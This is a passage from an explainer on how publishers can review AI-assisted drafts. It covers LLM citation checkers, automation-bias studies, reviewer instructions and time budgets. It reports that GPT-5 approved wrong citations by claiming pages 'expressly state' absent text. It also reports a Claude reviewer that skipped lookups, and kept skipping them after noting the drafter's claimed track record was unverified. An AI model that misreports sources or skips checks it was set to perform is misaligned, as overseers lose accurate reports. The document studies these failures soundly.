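Verma tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the "mini" version of each, GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Leung and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Pro, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, have superseded most of these and may do better, but newer models did not always do better in the legal test.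 On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and the older Sonnet 4 caught 48%, although Opus raised far fewer false alarms. A publisher would have to test the model it uses.

In one of Verma's examples, a court opinion quotes a ruling about judging statements in context. He changed the page number in the citation so that it pointed to a passage about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation, falsely stating that the page contained a sentence about context. It gave a similar explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, claiming that the page "expressly states" something that isn't there.

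Most of the wrong-page examples contained quotations. When GPT-5 approved one of these by mistake, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An exact search for the quoted words would have flagged those pages, so software should run that search first, and the model shouldn't be able to overrule it. Telling the models to check for the quoted words also helped. GPT-5 caught 69% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 56%, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 17%.

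### A second AI as the reviewer

Some publishers will be tempted to hand the whole review to another AI. The best argument for this is that software can check the 300th claim as thoroughly as the third and recheck everything after each edit. Rechecking would help with late changes like those Rosenbaum suspects in his book.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks publication until every claim with a figure is linked to an exact quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed, one because it contradicted its source and four because they went further than the evidence, even though the writer had read the papers and had no deadline. This is a single, self-reported case, but it shows that such a check can find errors in careful work.

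A second AI can also open sources, but websites block it from some of them. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked two AI agents to find the 102 Spanish plume articles. OpenAI's Codex found 42 without a university library login and 82 with one, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 without and 79 with. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests even for free articles. Searching for articles is harder than opening a given list, and attaching copies to the source file would remove much of the difficulty. An AI reviewer must still list the sources it could not open, because otherwise "no problems found" could mean that it never read them.

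Another objection is that the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If the drafting model misreads a table, a model trained on similar material may misread it too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two AI judges of biomedical citations had an agreement score of 0.755 with each other, but only 0.29 and 0.51 with a human reader, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human wasn't a medical expert, though, and may have been the one who was wrong. The result was similar in *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, where agreement between Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model met its threshold but a blinded human check fell below its own.

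Zhang and colleagues, however, found close agreement between their AI judge and two human annotators on 70 cases, with scores of 0.81 and 0.86. They also found no sign that the judge favoured its own answers. It may have done well because it had only one claim and a few short quotations to assess. A model that must first split a draft into claims can also fail by dropping a claim, which then goes unchecked.

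The remaining worry is that a green "verified" tick invites automation bias in the human reviewer, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Suppose that four of the 40 claims in the flood-wall draft are unsupported. At the rates GPT-5.4 achieved with extended reasoning on wrong pages in court opinions, it would flag two or three of the four, along with about five of the 36 good claims. Roughly 33 claims would get a tick, and a reviewer who trusted the ticks would publish the one or two among them that are unsupported.

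There is little direct evidence on whether warnings on some claims make editors check the others less carefully. The closest evidence comes from a software development study cited by Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*. Programmers with AI help found more minor problems in code but no more of the serious ones. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues suggest that the help may draw attention towards easier problems. Such a shift would be bad for editing, but the study concerned code, and its result doesn't show that programmers with AI help missed more serious problems.

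### What the reviewer should see, and when

The results of link, reference and quotation checks should go first to the writer, who can replace a dead link or correct a misquotation before anyone else spends time on it. The reviewer should then get any unresolved results with the draft, because they are quick to confirm and hiding them would waste time. Each result should state what the software did, such as "Words found in transcript at 14:32", rather than "quotation verified", which suggests that someone has also checked the speaker and the context.

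The reviewer should read the draft against the source file and record a decision on each claim before seeing an AI model's opinion on whether the passages support the claims. None of these studies compared this order with the reverse among working editors, so the argument for waiting depends on the risk of automation bias. Waiting adds little work, since the reviewer has to read the passages anyway.

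The reviewer should see the model's warnings but not its approvals, for the reason shown in the flood-wall arithmetic. Each warning should show the claim beside the passage and needs only a plain "check this again", without the model's explanation, which may cite words that aren't in the passage. In *GANDR* (2026), an AI checker and two people with legal training often agreed that a claim lacked support, but they chose the same label, out of four, only 46% of the time. If a warning concerns a claim the reviewer has already approved, the reviewer goes back to the source and decides again.

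## Getting the reviewer to look for errors

A reviewer who has the draft, the source file and the results of the software checks can still approve the text without looking for errors. In experiments, volunteers and doctors often accepted AI mistakes they could have caught. A publisher can make this less likely by deciding what the reviewer reads first, what question they answer and what they must write down, and by choosing a reviewer who did not help produce the draft.

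### Why people accept wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that feels right. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

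In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

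That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. A reviewer's confidence in a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is correct.

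In the third experiment, which tested a remedy, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback together, so it's unclear which helped. Editors rarely get such feedback on the errors they miss.

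Participants could solve these puzzles by thinking, but an editor needs the source. Participants could also ignore the chatbot, while a reviewer of an AI-assisted draft always starts with the AI's words.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to publishing. The researchers paid people with relevant expertise to edit research paper abstracts until reviewers would accept them. When the editors did not know who had written an abstract, they changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found the AI-written ones more readable. This doesn't show that the editors missed errors, since a readable abstract may need less editing.

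When Hazra and colleagues told the editors where each abstract came from, the amount of editing evened out, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. The label had only minor effects on how they treated the AI-written ones, so writing "AI-assisted" at the top of a draft probably won't make its reviewer much more careful.

### Doctors who missed errors in AI drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors a task very similar to editing. The doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to review, edit and "send". Four of the replies contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

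- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, a detection rate (the share of errors present that a reviewer finds) of about one-third. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

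Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per reply must have edited the draft and left the error in place. Edits were poor evidence of checking here, as they were with Rosenbaum's 4,000 tracked changes.

The diabetes case is the most worrying for editors. The child's symptoms were in the message the doctors were answering, so they did not have to search for a source, yet only five of them caught the problem. Putting the evidence next to the draft makes a check possible, but the reviewer still has to compare the two.

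The simulation has limits as a guide to newsrooms. The doctors knew their subject far better than most editors know theirs, which should have helped them, but they knew that no real patient would receive the reply. Biro and colleagues had no comparison group reviewing drafts by human colleagues, in which the doctors might have missed just as many errors.

A second medical experiment did have a comparison group. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations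 for three of the six cases.

Doctors with the sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the faulty set. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Roughly 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the gap to the faulty advice. But the trial compared good AI advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any. Diagnosing a patient is also further from editing than correcting a drafted reply is. The trial is relevant here mainly because twenty hours of training did not stop doctors from following bad advice. There was no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped a little.

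### A journalist who knew the risk

Peter Vandermeersch had good reason to know better. He had edited NRC, a Dutch daily, and then run the Irish arm of its Belgian owner, Mediahuis. In late 2025 he became the group's fellow for "Journalism and Society" and wrote a newsletter. Its central theme was the need to maintain journalistic standards in the age of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

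In March 2026 NRC revealed that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations that did not appear in the articles and studies he cited. Seven of the people he had quoted confirmed they had not made the statements in those publications. He had quoted Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, as saying that the next frontier of journalism was "immersive understanding". She told NRC she certainly hoped she hadn't said it, because it made her sound like an idiot.

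The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026) quotes Vandermeersch admitting that he summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool and worked from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. VietNamNet's *Nhà báo kỳ cựu bị đình chỉ vì rơi vào ảo giác*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, says he also admitted making the mistake he had often warned colleagues about, and that the human oversight he had always advocated had not happened.

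His employer, Mediahuis, also had rules, and its chief executive said that the group's strict AI policy treated human oversight as essential. Yet some of the posts also ran as articles in the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, and it is unclear whether anyone at either paper looked up a quotation. Vandermeersch could have remembered all his own warnings and still published the line about Bell, because nothing in his routine required him to open the article it supposedly came from.

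A publisher that responds to such a case with a training day or a stern memo is giving its staff what Vandermeersch already had.

### Reading the source before the draft

Psychologists have tried to reduce automation bias by making people form their own view before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested several versions of this, which they called "cognitive forcing". These procedures make it harder to accept the AI's recommendation quickly, for instance by requiring people to commit to an answer first or to ask before seeing the recommendation. They found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on wrong advice.

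Later studies mostly support having people decide before they see the AI's answer, with some exceptions. The best recent evidence is an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Its nearly 800 participants ranged from members of the public to primary care doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. This was true even of the doctors, who otherwise resisted its bad advice well.

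In some earlier studies summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who decided before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but one study found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Experts who decided first also tended to ignore the AI when it was more accurate than they were. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

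Reviewers who form their own view first can still be swayed by the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical professionals estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, both with and without seeing an AI's figure. When they saw the figure, they shifted towards it, giving it nearly as much weight as their own independent estimate, whether or not the AI's figure was accurate.

Overall, deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to help people resist wrong advice but also to make them ignore some good advice. That is a fair trade at a review gate, where the reviewer's main job is to find errors. But these studies used images and diagnoses, which people can judge before they see the AI's answer. A reviewer can't do quite the same with a news article, because the article is the AI's answer. The nearest equivalent is to read the source before the draft and write down what it establishes.

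This is easy to do with the source file from the flood-wall example. The reviewer hides the column of claims, reads each passage, writes a line about it and only then reveals the claim. For claim 19, a reviewer who had written "41 of the 62 failed walls had missed an inspection" would find it hard to overlook that the passage doesn't support the word "caused". A reviewer who had read the draft first would already have a cause in mind, and might read the passage as confirming it.

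Some passages make little sense without a question. The writer can add a neutral one, such as "Which facts about the failed walls are on page 47?" A question like "Did poor maintenance cause the failures?" would give away the claim.

Reading the source before the draft is most useful for causes, scientific findings and legal rules, where the usual error is a claim that goes further than its evidence. It also helps with omissions, because a reviewer who has already listed the source's main points may notice that the draft is missing one. Quotations don't need this step, since the reviewer has to compare them word for word anyway.

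### Explanations and warning lights

Writers can explain to the reviewer why each passage supports its claim, or have the chatbot do it, but the evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight doctors give an AI's advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. In Xu's experiment, a fluent explanation improved the performance of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right, but worsened it by about 21% when the AI was wrong.

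By contrast, *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved the diagnoses of 101 American radiologists more than other formats did. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that may reconcile these results by showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a publisher, this favours putting the passage itself in the source file, where the reviewer can check it in seconds, and leaving out any argument about what it proves.

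One recent trial gives some reason to doubt the advice to show reviewers an AI model's warnings but not its approvals. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were faulty. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations.

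A signal that includes green lights can therefore do more good than no signal. The trial did not test warnings alone, or a light that appears after the doctor has decided, so it cannot show that the green lights helped. Red lights were also unusually valuable because half of the cases contained errors, whereas an editor checking a draft with four bad claims in 40 would see mostly green lights.

### Asking what is false, and getting the answer in writing

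"What here is false?" is a better question to ask a reviewer than the more natural "Is this ready?", because it prompts the reviewer to check the sources. An editor who is asked whether an explainer is ready can say yes because it reads well, its argument holds together and the deadline is in ten minutes.

None of the experiments above compared the two questions, so the case for the second one rests on reasoning. The second question may lead some reviewers to feel obliged to find something, and they will object to a rounded figure or an adverb to show that they tried. It also misses claims that may well be true but have no evidence behind them, like claim 33, that the ministry held the report back. Asking the narrower question "Which words in the source support this claim?" deals with both problems. The reviewer can answer it for every claim, including the sound ones, and a blank answer marks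 a claim that may lack support.

The reviewer should answer in writing for each claim, because it is hard to write down the words that decide a claim without opening the source. The record also lets somebody else see what the reviewer did, which was impossible with Relotius's checker at Der Spiegel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things. A signed written finding makes a reviewer more accountable, so this supports the practice indirectly, but the report's statement is general and does not come from a test of editors.

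Written findings can become a formality too. A tired reviewer will tick all 40 boxes if the form has one for each claim, or write "OK" or "checked" if it asks for a comment. The form should instead ask for a detail the reviewer has to look up in the source, such as the number in the table or the verb in the statute. A reviewer set on avoiding the work could still copy these details from the source file without thinking. For a few of the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, the form should therefore also ask for something the writer did not copy into the file, such as the sentence that follows the passage.

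### Choosing someone who did not write or prompt the draft

A writer who prompted a chatbot has already seen its answer by the time they review it, so they cannot follow a procedure that requires reviewers to form their own view first. They may also have spent an hour improving the wording of a false claim. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to regard an AI's reasoning as their own. If so, writers who are asked whether they checked the AI's work could sincerely say yes when they had not.

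An outsider has no such history, but also won't notice that a quotation sounds wrong, as the reporter who did the interview may. It is best for the writer to check the draft while building the source file, and for somebody else to check it again, starting from the sources. Independence alone achieves little, as the 30 or so people who worked on Rosenbaum's book showed.

Subject knowledge also helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got more than half of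 these mammograms wrong.

A publisher that must choose between an independent generalist and the specialist who prompted the draft should generally pick the generalist, who can find much of the missing knowledge in the source file and send technical claims to another specialist. Independent review is harder to arrange for a one-person newsletter. The simplest solution is for two writers to review each other's work. If that isn't possible, the writer can wait a day and then go through the passages with the claims hidden. This check is weaker, but it would probably have exposed many of Vandermeersch's quotations, which did not appear in the works he cited.

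### When errors become rare

As AI models make fewer errors, reviewers may become more likely to miss the ones that remain. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. In their experiment, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters for airport luggage screening and for reading mammograms. One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing give up on each search sooner. Another is that they need more evidence before they call something a target.

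An editor who has checked 300 sound claims in a row may treat the next one the same way. Biro and colleagues suspected something similar in their doctors, since most of the AI drafts were fine. But this remains a guess, because they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, and four in 18 is not very rare. The effect may also be weaker when checking claims than when scanning images, because a reviewer who must write a finding for every claim cannot stop searching early.

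If errors become rarer, reviewers could get worse at finding them without the published text getting worse. Suppose a flood-wall draft has four unsupported claims and the reviewer finds three, so one gets through. A better model then produces drafts with only one unsupported claim, but the reviewer has become less alert and finds it half the time. On average, half an error per draft now gets through instead of one, but review removes only half an error per draft instead of three.

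This becomes dangerous when the publisher credits the reviewer for there being fewer published errors. The publisher may then rely on the gate for riskier subjects, or for drafts from a worse tool, even though the reviewer's detection rate has fallen from 75% to 50%. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since better models are likely to stop making obvious mistakes first.

A publisher can make errors less rare for the reviewer by planting known mistakes and removing them before publication. Planted errors also provide the kind of feedback that accompanied the improvement in the third puzzle experiment, and using them is more honest than telling reviewers a false error rate.

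### What scepticism costs

A reviewer who looks for errors will sometimes object to true claims. If they wrongly query one in nine of the 36 sound claims in the flood-wall draft, the writer must answer four pointless questions. If the reviewer rewrites those claims instead of querying them, some may become false.

Medical Economics reports that when AI alone did better than people, adding a person to check its work made the results worse. It also says that people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest in highly trained experts.

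This objection is weaker for a review gate than for a diagnosis. A doctor who overrides an AI often relies on judgement, which may be worse than the AI's. A reviewer should override a draft only by citing a source passage that contradicts it, or because no passage supports it. The writer can then settle most false alarms by reading the same few lines. People can also become more sceptical of wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, as the third puzzle experiment showed.

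Delay is harder to avoid. Even without a strict gate, AI drafts can create editing work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations in which AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing. Reading sources before the draft adds more time, so some of the time a newsroom hoped to save with AI will go into checking.

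Reviewers may also dislike the procedure. *From Evidence to Decision* summarises studies in which people who saw the AI's answer first felt more confident, worked faster and rated the AI as more practical. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A publisher that surveys its editors about a new review form should expect complaints and not take them as proof that the form is failing. But it should take complaints about pointless steps seriously, because editors will skip those steps when they are busy.

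Saving the slowest checks for the claims that need them can limit the annoyance. The model instruction below reserves blind reading for the 24 claims that are neither quotations nor figures.

### A one-page instruction for the flood-wall draft

The instruction combines the choices above. Some reasoning or evidence supports each one, but the combination is untested, so a publisher will probably need to adjust it.

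> **Flood-wall explainer, version 3: instruction to the reviewer**
>
> Find claims that are false or that the sources do not support. Someone else will edit the style. We don't know whether this draft contains errors, and you can stop publication. Before opening the draft, read the report's summary and the ratings table on page 31, including its notes, and list the five facts that a reader most needs. Next, open the source file with the claims hidden. For each of the 24 claims marked "other", read the passage and the paragraphs around it, and write one line on what it establishes. Then reveal the claims and compare each one with your line, watching for words that go further than the source, such as "caused", "most", "must" and "never". For the 10 figures, check the number, unit, date and definition in the original table, and redo any calculation. For the six quotations, compare every word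 with the recording or the speaker's own text, and check what comes just before and after. For claims 4 and 19, get the recording and the report from the ministry yourself instead of using the writer's copies. Mark each of the 40 claims as supported, contradicted, not supported or could not check, and add the words or number that decided it. "OK" is not a finding. Then read the whole draft and list any unnumbered claims and anything missing that would change a reader's view. Only after that, open the AI model's warnings and return to the source for each one. Send your findings to the writer without rewriting the claims yourself. Do not approve the draft while any claim is contradicted, not supported or unchecked.

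A few of the completed findings might look like this:

| Claim | What the source establishes | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the chief engineer's quotation | "We are patching walls we should have replaced ten years ago." Heard at 14:32 in the ministry's recording. | Supported |
| 11, walls rated poor | 1,240 of 8,300. A note under the table excludes walls on private land. | Not supported as worded: add the exclusion |
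| 19, cause of the failures | 41 of 62 failed walls had missed at least one inspection. Nothing on cause. | Not supported: state the missed inspections only |
| 33, report held back for three months | No record found | Could not check: find a record or cut |

The note about private land shows why the reviewer should open the table and not rely on the passage the writer copied. The writer's numbers for claim 11 were accurate, and a software search would have matched them. But the explainer also says landowners must repair the flood walls on their land (claim 27), so readers would assume the ministry's figures included those walls.

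## Setting the time per draft and the load per reviewer

The one-page instruction requires the reviewer to check 40 claims, and nobody can do that in the ten minutes before a deadline. Whoever assigns the work needs to know roughly how long a full check takes and how many drafts one person can check in a day.

### A time budget for the flood-wall draft

This budget assumes a complete source file, so the reviewer spends the time comparing claims with passages instead of hunting for documents.

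| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Figures | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Other claims | 24 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Reading the whole draft | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | **83** |

Figures take longest because the reviewer has to check the unit, date and definition and redo any calculation. Suppose the reviewer has five hours a day for checking, after writers' questions, corrections and other work. Three such drafts take just over four hours, and a fourth would exceed the five.

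The minutes are assumptions, and nobody seems to have published claim-by-claim timings of professional fact-checkers. The closest measured figure comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. At that ratio, 83 minutes of review would suit an article that takes about five hours to write by hand, which is plausible for 1,200 words on a long government report. But the GDPval experts were grading the work for a test and may not have checked every claim.

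Eighty-three minutes is probably too little for a reviewer who follows the whole instruction. The budget leaves out reading the report's summary beforehand, getting the recording from the ministry and writing a finding for each claim. If those add half an hour, the reviewer can do two drafts a day instead of three. A publisher can replace these guesses by timing its own reviewers on ten drafts. It should do this in a quiet week, when reviewers can take as long as they need.

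Now suppose twelve drafts arrive in a day, which can easily happen with a chatbot. The same five hours allow 25 minutes per draft, less than the 42 needed to check the quotations and figures alone. Reading the draft leaves 20 minutes, enough to check about nine of the 40 claims. Even a conscientious reviewer who has to return all twelve by evening will approve most claims without checking them.

### How much checking is worth the time

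Some drafts may not deserve 83 minutes. Lijo, an independent researcher, offers a formula for how long a person should spend checking an AI's work. It uses four quantities:

- q is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs somebody later.

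The formula assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding a given error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), which rises quickly and then flattens. If k is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute of later trouble. Finding an error saves c − R minutes. At the start, a minute of checking has roughly a q/k chance of finding one, so it saves about q(c − R)/k minutes. The saving shrinks as the reviewer goes on, because any error has become less likely to be still hiding. The reviewer should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at:

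**best checking time = k ln(q/q0), where q0 = k/(c − R)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q0 is the error rate at which the first minute of checking saves as much time as it takes. If errors are rarer than that, checking takes more time than it saves.

In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error counts as ten hours lost. q0 is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes. The reviewer then finds about 92% of the errors, and 0.85% of drafts are published with an error.

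If a better AI model cuts the share of drafts with an error from 10% to 1%, the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to less than one, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. Making errors easier to find reduces both. If a good source file halves k to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls to about eight minutes, and the share of drafts that go out with an error halves to 0.42%. On these assumptions, a publisher that wants fewer published errors should improve its source files before it pays for a better model.

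Trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors that escape far outweigh that saving, leaving a net loss of about 33 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. A publisher that doesn't know its error rate should therefore assume a high one.

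The formula makes the unrealistic assumptions that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs never introduce new errors, and that the reviewer knows the true error rate, raises no false alarms, and keeps checking for the full time after finding an error. Lijo shows that the logarithm no longer holds if the chance of finding an error follows a different curve, although over-trusting reviewers still never check more or miss less. Measuring harm in minutes is also awkward for journalism, because a false accusation can lead to someone losing their job, and no amount of newsroom time makes up for that.

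### Why the formula gives 12 minutes and the budget 83

The 10% in Lijo's example is the chance that a draft contains a single error. In the flood-wall draft, 10% of the *claims* are unsupported, so it contains four errors. Five minutes is also too short for the average search if the reviewer goes claim by claim, because a reviewer who checks 40 claims in 78 minutes will take about 39 minutes on average to reach a single bad one.

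Lijo's reasoning fits a review gate better when a publisher applies it to one claim at a time. Checking a figure takes three minutes and catching a wrong one saves 590 minutes, so the check saves time on average if the figure has more than a 3/590 chance of being wrong, or about 0.5%. The threshold is about 0.3% for every other claim, including the quotations. In a draft where one claim in ten is bad, every claim's chance of being wrong is well above these thresholds. The 78 minutes of claim checks could save up to 4 × 590 minutes, or about 39 hours.

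A full check would be harder to justify for a draft with only a 10% chance of containing one error, because it would take 78 minutes and save an average of 59. The publisher would have a reason to check only some of the claims, unless an escaped error took up more than about 13 hours. If a harmless error, such as a wrong street name, takes half an hour to correct after publication and ten minutes before, a 90-second check saves time on average only if the name has more than a 7.5% chance of being wrong.

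### What happened when AI reviewers trusted the draft

Lijo also tested part of this theory, but on AI reviewers, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each error that got through as ten hours.

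In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer was following the arithmetic in its instructions, although its behavior looks like complacency. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check would lose 18 minutes on average (0.03 × 600), while looking up all nine figures would take 27. The mistake was in what Lijo had told it. The reviewer's response to a warning is harder to excuse. In another version, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

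The AI reviewer missed errors only when it had not looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure. In a separate test, a reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter's reliability checked every figure in all 20 briefs. A publisher that uses an AI reviewer should therefore require these lookups and not reassure the reviewer about the drafting tool.

This was a small study by one independent researcher, who tested one reviewer model on one kind of task and prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not register them with an outside registry. Others should repeat the experiment before a publisher relies on the percentages.

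Lijo cites a human parallel, an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave consultants a business task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. We can't tell from the experiment whether the consultants using GPT-4 checked too little or checked and were still convinced.

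### Patent examiners with less time per application

The best evidence on human reviewers comes from the US Patent Office. Its examiners must grant a patent unless they can state a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time to find one has to grant the patent. A review gate works the same way if a draft goes out unless the reviewer objects.

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, studied 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Each promotion cut the time allowed per application by 10% to 15%. The allowance fell by about half between the lowest and highest grades in the study, and for applications in artificial intelligence it fell from 45.1 hours to 23.4. They compared examiners with their own earlier records, so differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain the results. Supervisors also assigned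 applications mostly at random.

As examiners' time halved, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points (13% to 28%), depending on the statistical method. They also seem to have searched less, since their share of the earlier patents and publications cited in each new patent fell by four points. Fewer of their rejections were for obviousness, which takes longer to establish than other grounds. Owners were less likely to renew patents that examiners granted at higher grades. This suggests that the extra patents were of lower quality, although owners also let valid patents lapse when they aren't making money.

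The pattern might instead reflect carelessness, because the last two promotions give examiners authority to sign off on more of their own decisions. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, where formal supervision stayed the same. They then tended to fall as examiners spent longer in a grade, which fits people learning to cope with a tighter time limit better than it fits growing carelessness. Supervisors may still have relaxed their checks informally, and Frakes and Wasserman could not count how many of the extra patents were invalid.

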